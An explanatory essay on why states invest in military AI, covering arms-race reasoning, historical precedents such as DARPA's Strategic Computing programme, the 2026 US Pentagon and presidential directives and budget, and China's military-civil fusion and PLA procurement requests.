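# Why states invest in advanced AI for military use: cyber operations, targeting, intelligence, logistics and autonomy

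## The basic argument for military investment in AI

Armed forces have funded artificial intelligence (AI) since the early decades of computing. They now use it, or are trying to, in most of their work, including breaking into networks, sorting photographs and intercepted messages, choosing targets, moving supplies and steering drones. Advanced AI means the most capable general models of the day, called frontier models, and the systems that companies and armed forces build on them. An AI agent is a model that uses tools and software itself to carry out a task with many steps.

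A state can invest in AI in four ways. It can pay for development. Israel, for example, funds military systems intended to predict rocket launches and analyse video, according to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018). It can buy from a company, as the US defence department did when it hired Google for Project Maven, a programme to automate the analysis of drone footage. It can secure privileged access, as the US did in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers of frontier models, agreed to let a government institute test major new models before their release. And it can deny AI to rivals, as the US Commerce Department did in October 2022 when it restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) mentions a blunter form of denial, Iran's targeting of data centres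 with drones.

### The argument

The case for doing this on a large scale, and soon, rests on four claims:

- AI makes armed forces more effective.
- Military advantage is relative, so a rival's gain is one's own loss.
- A late start is hard to make good.
- Rivals will invest whatever one does.

If all of that is true, a government should invest now. Politicians and officials usually make this argument more briefly. Russian president Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", and in its national AI strategy that year, China proposed to "build China's first mover advantage". In its 2018 AI strategy, the Pentagon warned that Chinese and Russian investments "threaten to erode our technological and operational advantages" (quoted in Bowne, 2023, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative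 Contracts*).

If AI makes forces more effective and military advantage is relative, it follows only that a state should want AI at some point. The urgency comes from the difficulty of catching up. If copying the leader were cheap, a prudent defence ministry would wait, let others pay for the failures and buy what worked. The claim that rivals will invest anyway rules out mutual restraint, which would preserve the military balance and save money. The conclusion also depends on building fast not being too dangerous for the state that does it.

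Horowitz describes three kinds of AI that could make a military more effective. One directs machines such as drones without a pilot, another interprets information, and a third helps commanders run a battle by forecasting from large sets of data. He expects AI to speed up fighting even where people still make the final decision to kill. It could also make quantity more important again. Since 1945 modern militaries have preferred a few expensive, high-quality platforms, which large groups of cheap, networked machines could make vulnerable.

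Some reasons to invest in military AI don't depend on whether a rival has it. Rich countries with small populations, such as Australia, often struggle to recruit soldiers and would gladly substitute capital for labour. AI could also let democracies expose fewer of their own people to danger, and let autocrats who distrust their people depend on fewer of them. Nearly all of this was still a prospect in 2018, when Horowitz found no use of AI that had yet changed how a military fights.

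### The security dilemma

The claim that rivals will invest in military AI whatever a state does is hard to test, because they can see that state's own investment and may be reacting to it. Scholars of international politics call it a security dilemma when one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. For example, a data centre for defending networks looks to a rival much like one for attacking them. All sides can end up spending more and feeling no safer, even if none of them meant harm.

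Horowitz expects AI to produce such dilemmas whether it spreads slowly or quickly. If it spreads slowly, governments will hurry because they fear that a rival could gain a lead with technology they cannot copy. If it spreads quickly, they will feel they have to race just to keep up. A rival's progress in AI is also harder to observe than the construction of an aircraft carrier, so analysts will tend to assume the worst.

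Clancy and Naugle have drawn the process as a causal loop diagram, a chart showing which quantities raise or lower which others. In their model, the threat from an adversary prompts a state to put more chips, electricity, water and skilled workers into AI. The adversary does the same, or tries to damage the first state's supplies of those things. The diagram shows clearly how an AI arms race could feed itself, but it is not evidence that one is under way, because Clancy and Naugle assume from the start that AI becomes an instrument of national power and that competition follows. They have not yet turned the diagram into a numerical simulation.

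The argument for investing depends heavily on whether rivals would invest anyway or are reacting to what they see. If they would invest anyway, a state only loses by holding back. If they are reacting, its restraint might slow them too, but only if they can verify it, which is hard because AI is difficult to observe.

### Why AI differs from a single weapon

Most theories of military innovation are based on studies of particular weapons, such as the nuclear bomb or the aircraft carrier, but AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine. Economists call these general-purpose technologies. *Engines of power* (2023), by Ding and Dafoe, lists three characteristics of such technologies. They keep improving over a long period, they have varied uses across many industries, and they deliver their full benefits only when people adapt other technologies to them, as factories had to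 redesign their machine tools to benefit fully from electric motors. As a rough test, the paper notes that we can speak of the computerisation of an army but have no equivalent word for aircraft engines.

Calling AI a general-purpose technology is partly a forecast. Ding, writing in China Leadership Monitor, cites a study of job postings in which machine learning looked more likely to become one than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain.

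Governments paid for stealth aircraft and were the only customers, but Bowne observes that private firms pay for most AI and develop it mainly for civilian uses. The Pentagon therefore has to attract suppliers that don't need its business. Decision-makers at AI firms whom Bowne surveyed and interviewed described the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contract law and buying procedures, which he counts among the main obstacles. Commercial development also affects the basic argument for investment, because companies may sell their civilian products abroad and foreign competitors have a commercial motive to copy them.

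### Whether a late start is hard to make good

A first-mover advantage is a lasting benefit from reaching a capability before rivals do. Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that a state needs two things to adopt a new way of fighting (its "adoption capacity"): the money to buy or build the technology, and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and operates. When an innovation is expensive, purely military and disruptive to adopt, few states can follow and the lead lasts. Stealth is the extreme example. Railways, by contrast, offered little lasting advantage, because merchants wanted them as much as generals did and many countries soon had dense networks.

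Some features of AI favour rich states and early movers, while others help it spread. Training an advanced model takes a great deal of costly hardware, but running it takes much less, and the finished model is software that can be copied. Image recognition has a commercial market, but coordinating a battle at machine speed has no obvious civilian counterpart, and systems used in the field need protection against hacking and spoofing beyond what a shop needs. In his 2018 article, Horowitz left open which features would matter more. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he argues that because AI is general-purpose, first-mover advantages will be limited in most of its applications.

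A military can also lose its lead in a technology because of how it is organised. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals, who had made their careers in battleships, used carriers to launch spotter planes for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and saw that a carrier could be a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union later spent decades trying to master carrier warfare and failed. Horowitz thinks the leading military power is most at risk of this kind of failure, because its officers have the least reason to think anything needs to change.

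The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reaches a related conclusion from economic history. He told Wang (2025) in an interview that the countries that led past industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies across their whole economies, which he calls diffusion, and not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions. He and Allan Dafoe of the AI company DeepMind have applied the idea to armies, using electricity as the test case.

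People at the time expected electric weapons. A 1911 magazine article pictured the wars of 1950, with invisible currents blowing up ammunition stores and the gun as obsolete as the bow and arrow. According to Ding and Dafoe, militaries instead got searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of naval gunfire, along with factories that could make weapons in enormous numbers. These changes came slowly. The US Navy, for example, could have adopted radio from 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

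Some countries did far better than others, and Ding and Dafoe trace the difference to civilian industry. Before the First World War, the Russian military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and subsidised manufacturers, and Japan sent a delegation to study its electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and relied on foreigners for transformers and measuring instruments. At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans had access to detailed Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Russia stayed much closer to Britain in submarines, which needed only a small body of specialists. Ding and Dafoe reason that if general poverty or a hostile military culture had been the cause, the submarines should have suffered as well.

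They disagree with Horowitz about who benefits. He suggested that commercially driven AI could narrow the gap between the United States, China and others; they think a general-purpose technology can entrench strong militaries that also have strong civilian industries behind them. On either view, a rival gains little from having the best model for a year, but a shortage of engineers and of officers willing to reorganise could take decades to repair. A late start is therefore still hard to make up, but because of people rather than models, which is a reason to spend more on training and procurement and less on reaching the next model first.

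The comparison with electricity is limited evidence because it is a single case, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge. They suggest that AI's gestation could last until around the 2050s by applying electricity's timetable to AI, starting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. They also cite some evidence that the wait for economic gains has shortened from one general-purpose technology to the next. It may shorten again because AI agents, unlike electricity, can do part of the installation by writing some of the software that fits AI into an existing system.

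The diffusion theory is also mainly about economic growth. Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that his testimony had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. For example, a tool that finds flaws in an opponent's software might be valuable as soon as one agency has it, even if industry has not widely adopted it. A first-mover advantage in the old sense seems most plausible for tools like this.

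### The argument before 2017

Similar reasoning about a different rival led the United States to fund military AI forty years ago. In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for high-risk research, announced a programme to create machine intelligence. *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA's plan for the programme, put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million and named three applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system to help manage battles around an aircraft carrier.

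The planners explained that American forces relied on computers to hold their own against larger armies, but that the computers of the day could not handle unexpected situations. In an example they gave from a recent war, four aircraft approached a computer-controlled radar together and then split up in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all of them, and programmers at home needed several days to correct the fault.

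Concern about Japan did as much as any battlefield problem to win support for the American Strategic Computing programme. The Japanese government had announced a "Fifth Generation" computer project aimed at AI, which many in Congress found more alarming than the Soviet Union, according to Roland and Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002). Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, held that the nation dominating information processing would possess "the keys to world leadership in the twenty-first century".

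By 1993 DARPA had spent an extra $1 billion on computer research without achieving machine intelligence. It did have much faster parallel computers and a planning tool, DART, which the military used in 1990 to move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. The outcome fits the basic argument a little awkwardly, because Japan was investing too, yet the American lead over it in AI and software engineering grew during the decade. Roland and Shiman credit many programmes besides DARPA's for that lead, and report that some supporters of DARPA's programme thought the Japanese were already on the wrong track before the United States responded.

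The Gulf War of 1991 offered better evidence that technology could decide a campaign. William Perry, a former Pentagon research chief and later defence secretary, attributed the American edge largely to new military technology, as Tsukamoto notes in a paper for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. Two analysts picked out five technologies as typical of the air campaign: stealth, laser-guided bombs, anti-radar missiles, refuelling aircraft and a secure telephone.

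China did not fight in the 1991 Gulf War but changed its military strategy because of it. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's New Military Strategy* reports that China's 1993 strategic guideline, the third major change since 1949, was based on an assessment that the war had shown a fundamental shift in how states fight. MIT's *The (evolving) art of war*, an account of the political scientist Taylor Fravel's research, describes Chinese military leaders watching the war on television and recognising a new era of precision air power. China seems more likely to have been reacting to what another state had shown it could do than following a plan it would have pursued anyway.

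By 2014 officials in Washington worried that America's military lead was shrinking. That November Chuck Hagel, then defence secretary, announced a Defense Innovation Initiative to develop robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and 3D printing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative* (2014) reported that he compared it to the 1950s strategy of building up nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces. Officials soon spoke of a "third offset", the second having been the stealth and precision weapons that the Pentagon began developing in the 1970s. According to The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014), Hagel acknowledged that the Pentagon did not dominate the technologies it hoped to exploit and would have to go to businesses and universities for ideas. His predecessors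 had not faced this difficulty to the same degree.

In 2018 Horowitz judged that American military spending on AI had not caught up with the rhetoric. The Navy, for example, could have bought an armed, potentially stealthy drone based on an experimental aircraft that could land itself on a carrier. Instead, it bought a drone tanker to refuel piloted jets.

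## The United States: the 2026 directives and their funding

In 2026 the US government issued two directives telling its military to adopt AI faster, and asked Congress for $58.5 billion to fund AI and the networks that link commanders to their forces. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed the first directive in January, and President Donald Trump signed the second in June. By early December Congress had not settled the funding.

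### The Pentagon's January memorandum

On 9 January the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, issued a strategy memorandum in which Hegseth gives orders to his senior civilian and military staff (Department of War, 2026). He predicts that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade" and describes the change as a race driven by the pace of American companies. He writes that the United States is already ahead and must build on its lead. He lists its advantages as computing power, new models, entrepreneurs, capital markets, and two decades of data from military and intelligence operations "that no other military can replicate".

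Hegseth asserts most of this without arguing for it, and he does not estimate how far behind any rival is. The data may be the most durable advantage he lists, since a rival can buy chips and copy models but cannot collect twenty years of American combat records. However, many of those records come from wars against insurgents, and it's unclear how much they would help against a major power.

To set an example for the rest of the department, Hegseth chose seven "pace-setting projects":

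- **Swarm Forge** brings elite combat units together with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI, and against it.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target through striking it to assessing the result.
- **Ender's Foundry** speeds up work on simulations, to keep American forces ahead of opponents who use AI.
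- **Open Arsenal** aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- **Project Grant** concerns deterrence, which Hegseth wants to move from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". He does not explain further.
- **GenAI.mil** gives the department's three million military and civilian staff direct access to leading commercial models.
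- **Enterprise Agents** develops AI agents for the department's office work.

The Pentagon had already launched at least one of these projects, GenAI.mil, the month before, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Each project has a single leader, who reports progress every month and had six months to give users a first demonstration. The armed services, commands and agencies each had 30 days to pick at least three projects of their own to run the same way. Hegseth also threatened the budgets of military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

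Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Because rivals can also get models that are on the market, any advantage would have to come from using them sooner and more widely. This is closer to Ding's argument about spreading a technology than to a race for the best model, and Hegseth describes adoption rates as one of the "decisive variables" of the period.

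A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth's list of possible "blockers" includes testing, certification, contracting, hiring and restrictions on sharing data. The board could therefore drop a safety test unless Congress had written it into law. Congress has shown some interest in doing so. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that the House and Senate committee versions of the 2026 defence authorisation act both required the Pentagon to develop rules for governing AI and set up teams to oversee and assess models.

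The memorandum's most quoted judgment is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend, but officials also use it for agreement between offices, and the surrounding sentences are about learning speed and cycle times. He may be accepting that some models will not behave as intended, or only that parts of the Pentagon will not always agree. He makes no exception for dangerous uses in either case, so the judgment applies to choosing a target as well as to drafting a travel order.

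Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to measure how fast it deploys systems, how much people use them and how they affect missions. He wants future funding to depend mainly on usage and mission effect. He did not ask for a count of errors or failures. He wanted a benchmark for only one quality, "model objectivity", by which he meant freedom from ideological tuning.

### Memorandum 11

Trump's directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is dated 5 June and covers the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies as well as the Pentagon. It replaced a memorandum by President Joe Biden. Trump's reasons overlap with Hegseth's. He argues that AI can protect American troops, spare civilians by making strikes more precise, and keep the country technically ahead of its adversaries. He blames earlier administrations for slowing adoption with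 bureaucracy while competitors deployed AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Neither he nor Hegseth names China in the published text.

The June directive gives much more weight than the January one to ensuring that the military's AI will be available in a war. Trump complains that his predecessors let the military become dependent on single suppliers. A state that buys its most advanced AI from a few companies can lose access to it without any enemy action.

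The policy has four pillars. Under *adoption*, agencies must look for missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers, and make frontier models widely available "without delay". *Adaptation* means using commercial or open-source technology from a range of suppliers, and building or customising systems where security or the mission rules out a commercial one. *Assurance* requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must use contracts or other means to prevent suppliers from disabling them. *Accountability* makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use, and forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

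Trump defines the four qualities under assurance. A reliable system performs "as required, without failure, under given conditions", while a robust one also maintains a level of performance in other conditions, including some its designers did not intend. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct what it does. None of the definitions includes a number, so under "as required", whoever writes the requirement sets the acceptable failure rate.

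Steerability is close to what AI researchers call alignment. If Hegseth meant alignment in that sense, then in June Trump demanded a quality that Hegseth had been willing to compromise on in January.

Trump gave agencies 90 days for some tasks and 120 for others, which made them due on 3 September and 3 October. The main ones divide fairly evenly between faster adoption and safeguards:

| Due | Mainly for faster adoption | Mainly for safeguards |
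|---|---|---|
| 3 September | A plan for secure computing facilities | A governance policy for AI in national security systems; an update of the directive on autonomous weapons |
| 3 October | Faster buying from several suppliers; shared exchanges for data and models; a reserve of outside experts | Standard methods for testing AI; a joint strategy for managing its risks; partnerships with companies to protect their models |

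A classified annex was also due in September, and a training curriculum in October. Apart from the weapons directive, there appears to be no public account of what the agencies delivered by either date. This is only weak evidence that they were late, because the annex is secret and White House officials review the testing methods and risk strategy before any publication.

The Pentagon had already begun to buy from several suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

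### Speed and reliability

The two directives differ in how they prioritize speed and reliability. Hegseth puts speed first and treats testing as a possible obstacle. Trump demands both speed and testing and does not rank one above the other.

Suppose a company releases a new model and the Pentagon needs 60 days to test it for classified work. Under Hegseth's January memorandum, the AI office has 30 days to deploy the model, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive the test. Trump's Memorandum 11 requires officials to carry out the test and to provide the model without delay, but it has no rule for cases where they can't do both. Trump told agencies to bring their policies into line with his memorandum once the new guidance was out, so it should prevail over Hegseth's. How much this changes depends on guidance that is not public.

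In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen and Horowitz, two fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, separately assess Trump's directive. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the administration is treating speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". He argues that the government has to develop ways of trusting the models it depends on, because it did not build them and cannot easily give them up. He takes the assurance standard to mean that officials test a system before deployment, monitor it while it runs, and can cut it off as soon as it goes wrong.

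Nguyen's reading fits the text of Memorandum 11 well, but not the January memorandum. He also cautions that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. The government would need its own evaluators, testing methods and test range, and he wants Congress to fund them and write the main safeguards into law.

Michael Horowitz, the military innovation scholar cited above who later became a Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change. Experts in both parties have long wanted a human chain of command to be accountable for military AI. He doubts whether this White House will do what the memorandum requires, given how few limits on presidential power it has accepted.

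The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump's Memorandum 11 drops the framework that came with Biden's memorandum. That framework banned some uses of AI, marked others as high-impact and in need of extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC also criticises Memorandum 11's reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because the constitution protects noncitizens in the country as well.

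EPIC is right about the text, and its objection is compatible with Horowitz's view, because the broad principles can remain without the specific bans. Trump rescinded the old guidance immediately but gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy, so there was at least a gap between the two. If the new policy contains its own bans and minimum practices, EPIC's objection will be much weaker.

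Three months before Memorandum 11, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, raised a broader concern. *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026) warned that the Pentagon was spending tens of billions of dollars on new technologies "at breakneck speed", and that military AI without oversight and safeguards could endanger civil liberties and lives. The text of Memorandum 11 addresses some of this concern. Nguyen's condition suggests a way to test whether the memorandum does so in practice, by comparing how much the government spends on checking AI with how much it spends on buying it.

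### The 2027 request

In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October. It sought $1.1 trillion through the regular annual budget and the other $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Reconciliation usually provides one-time funding.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig has broken down the $58.5 billion for AI and command networks, which is separate from most of the money for drones, in Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*:

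| Purpose | Request, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 46.0 |
| Fitting AI into military systems and daily work | 6.8 |
| The Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, which support command and targeting | 2.3 |
| Research and development of AI | 2.2 |
| Remainder, not itemised | 1.2 |

Nearly four-fifths of the total would go on infrastructure. The Department of War has been buying scattered clusters of AI processors as the need arose, an approach its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes as inefficient and fiscally unsustainable. The department wants shared, largely government-owned facilities instead: a central core for training models, regional centres alongside the military's commands, and computers in containers for use in the field. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes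 a $29.5 billion plan for secure data centres and supercomputers, which appears to overlap with the $46 billion, so the two figures should not be added together.

The same budget overview has two smaller AI items. One is $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are secret. The other is an additional $500 million for the seven pace-setting projects, about a hundredth of the amount for infrastructure. None of the published categories is specifically for testing AI, though some may include money for it.

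In January Hegseth stressed adoption and planned to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies were investing in AI. The April request puts more weight on owning the hardware. Ownership has a clear military purpose, since secret work needs secure computers and a cloud company cannot withdraw a machine that the government owns. But ownership removes only half of the dependence that Nguyen describes, because the best models would still come from private companies. If Ding is right that people and organisations matter most, data centres are unlikely to be the Pentagon's main shortage.

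### What Congress did with it

The $46 billion, the $2.4 billion and the $500 million all depended on a reconciliation bill. Congress had funded the Pentagon this way only once before, in 2025, when it provided $150 billion. Some of that money was already paying for AI, since Hegseth had named the 2025 law as a funding source for his strategy.

By June, senators responsible for spending bills were casting doubt on the prospects of another reconciliation bill for defence, as Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’*. House appropriators meanwhile released a regular bill worth $1 trillion (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). In August, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 defense budget* (McDougall, 2026) reported that lawmakers backed the administration's spending ambitions in some areas but resisted how the Pentagon would spend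 the money.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a draft in mid-November. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* explains its approach. Senators argue that companies will not expand production on the basis of one-off payments. They also found that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. The delay is awkward for a strategy that depends on speed, because Congress had already provided the money.

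The Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-off requests into the regular budget, where funding is more dependable. According to its *Defense, 2027*, the main beneficiaries include long-term contracts for munitions ($40.6 billion), the planned Golden Dome missile defence ($9.4 billion) and the F-35 fighter ($5.7 billion). Those three leave about $13 billion for everything else, including drones, so the committee can have moved only a fraction of the $46 billion requested for AI infrastructure.

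At the end of October, *FY 2027 Defense Funding* (Daniels, 2026) listed regular defence funding and reconciliation among the business awaiting Congress after the midterm elections. A stopgap law was still funding the government in early December. It appears to have been due to expire on 11 December, based on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026). Stopgap laws generally continue the previous year's spending and do not pay for new programmes, so funding for the large AI data centres seems to have remained a request.

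### The complaint about software

In July, Adam Lackey argued in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (2026) that the White House had ordered rapid adoption of AI without funding the necessary software for the 2026 fiscal year. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI-enabled planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges that his company would benefit from the funding he wants.

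He explains that commands mostly buy such software from their operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and repairs. The war with Iran, which began on 28 February, had drained those accounts. The Pentagon put the war's cost at $29 billion by May and said the figure was incomplete. The Navy was already cutting exercises and flight hours.

On 24 June the White House asked Congress for an extra $87.6 billion, of which $67.1 billion was for defence. The request included $17.3 billion for operating costs and $21 billion for munitions, but had no line for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without any detail.

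Commands could still buy software from the replenished operating accounts, so the absence of a budget line does not show that they would go without it. The 2027 request also includes $6.8 billion for fitting AI into military systems, but that money could not help in the fiscal year Lackey was writing about. His stronger point is that a commander who wanted a planning tool that summer had to pay for it from the same money as flying hours and repairs. Lackey observes that the commands most in need of faster decisions are often the least able to afford the tools.

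## China: military AI plans, purchases and warnings

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan concerned research and industry, but the government also wanted AI to be "a strong support to command and decision-making", war-gaming and defence equipment. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul cite that passage in *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) as official encouragement to the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

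China's leaders often justify AI by its potential economic benefits. Xi Jinping has called AI a major driver of industrial transformation, as Yu notes in *Accurately Grasping the Frontier and Competitive Landscape of AI* (2026), an article for Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Xi also wants the PLA to complete its basic modernisation by 2035 and become a world-class force by the middle of the century. AI is important to that effort, according to Qi Haotian of Peking University in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *AI Development, Applications and Governance in China and the United States* (2026).

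### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese officials describe the PLA's modernisation as a sequence of three stages: mechanization (modern machinery), informatization (networks and data) and intelligentization, which adds AI that is supposed to analyse the data and speed up decisions. The PLA is working on the last two at once. Stokes explained in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), his testimony to a US congressional commission, that Beijing considers the sequence necessary to keep pace with changes in military technology.

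PLA theorists consider information the decisive element of modern war. Under their theory of "system destruction", an army wins by paralysing its opponent through strikes on the sensors, communications and command posts that hold a force together. A related concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", calls for using AI to find the weak points. On this theory, the PLA does not have to sink an American fleet if it can disable the fleet's sensors and communications. This requires picking out a few important targets from an enormous quantity of data, faster than human staff could.

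Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA doubts the quality of its officers and hopes to compensate with AI decision-support systems, which gather data and recommend actions while a person formally decides. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it has nothing like the two decades of combat records that Hegseth lists among American advantages. War games run by AI might fill part of the gap, but they are a doubtful substitute because a simulation depends on its designers' assumptions about war, and officers who have not fought are badly placed to correct them.

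American strength in networks and sensors gives the PLA another reason to invest in AI. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that PLA leaders judged those networks particularly vulnerable and were spending more on ways to jam and blind them. The PLA's own networks are vulnerable too. One remedy is to put AI on the drone or missile itself so that it can keep operating if it loses contact with its commanders, but this gives the machine more independence.

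Chinese defence experts have long seen AI as a chance to catch up with the United States or overtake it. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 journal articles published between 2020 and 2022, and many of them express this view. Many of the same experts worried that the PLA still lagged behind the American military in developing and fielding AI. As with Horowitz's example of aircraft carriers, the PLA can overtake only if its officers change how they work, and the PLA doubts those officers' abilities.

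### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military work. The country's state-owned defence conglomerates have struggled to develop the technology for intelligentized warfare, so the PLA increasingly looks for it in the commercial sector. The Pentagon also looks there, but China's leaders have made closer civil-military cooperation a national strategy.

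The policy has brought in many suppliers. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one. It concentrates on 338 of these, which Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US* describes as repeat winners. CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* reports that the older defence companies still led. In the 2021 study, which covered nearly 350 contracts from 2020, most suppliers of AI equipment were private technology companies founded after 2010. Both findings can be true, since a few conglomerates can win more work than many small newcomers.

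Shanghai Jiao Tong University is a good example of military-civil fusion. It signed 14 public defence contracts for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024, according to press reporting in OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. One was for a "kill web" at sea, a network that connects sensors with weapons. Under others, the university was to help track fast-moving targets, design underwater drones and make drone swarms more sensitive to changes in radio frequencies. Companies have gone further and sold finished hardware. Defense One (2025) describes Tengden's TB-001, a large drone similar to the American Reaper, as one of the first known complete military systems supplied to the PLA by a firm not owned by the state.

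If Ding and Dafoe are right about the importance of civilian industry, China starts from a much better position than Russia did with electricity. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, another contributor to Xiao and colleagues' collection, thinks the United States is concentrating resources on ever better models, while China is trying to spread AI through computing networks, factories and public services. However, he is writing about the civilian economy, and a long list of suppliers does not show that PLA units have learned to use what they buy.

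### What the PLA has asked for

The most detailed public evidence of the PLA's intentions comes from its requests for proposals, in which it describes a product and invites companies to bid. Probasco and colleagues gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests from January 2023 to December 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find these in a larger set of procurement documents, translated them with a model, then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals. They focused on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, and left most requests about robots, vehicles and chips for later studies.

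They found the PLA experimenting in almost every area. Among other things, it asked for:

- software to predict social unrest, political tensions and natural disasters from news, social media and business data;
- a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles;
- algorithms to recognise submarines from sonar data, and others to work out the orbits of satellites;
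- a "deepfake" system with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, from which users could swap the faces and heads of people in videos;
- translation of Ukrainian documents, perhaps to study a war that China is not fighting.

Many of the requests concern finding American ships and submarines or countering space systems, which fits the doctrine closely. Some are harder to interpret because the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a camera or radar detects. The analysts also included several short requests about satellites, although they could not tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics.

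The total also depends heavily on the definition of AI. Probasco and her colleagues counted virtual reality, data management and smart manufacturing as well as autonomous vehicles and language models. Datenna, a company that sells information on Chinese procurement, counted only 1,617 PLA tenders since 2020 by searching for two Chinese words for "smart" and "intelligence". Neither figure includes secret purchases. Probasco and her colleagues did not count requests by task, because many were too vague or covered several tasks, so their study shows the range of the PLA's interests better than its priorities. The documents are no longer online, and the study does not cite them individually, so outsiders cannot easily check the quotations.

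The analysts also found evidence that the PLA uses Chinese large language models and wants advanced American-designed chips. Their sample ends in December 2024, before the strongest current Chinese models were released. Several of those models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou, 2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 among the recent ones. A military that downloads such a model needs no contract with its developer, so tenders are likely to understate how much the PLA uses them. Downloading also avoids the risk that the developer will cut off the PLA's access, a risk that Trump's June directive tries to remove by contract.

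### What the PLA has in service

A request for proposals does not show that the PLA has a working weapon. None of the requests in the CSET study was for a major weapons system, and most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. Even a contract award shows only that the PLA has chosen a supplier. The supplier may fail to deliver, or the PLA may try the product and drop it.

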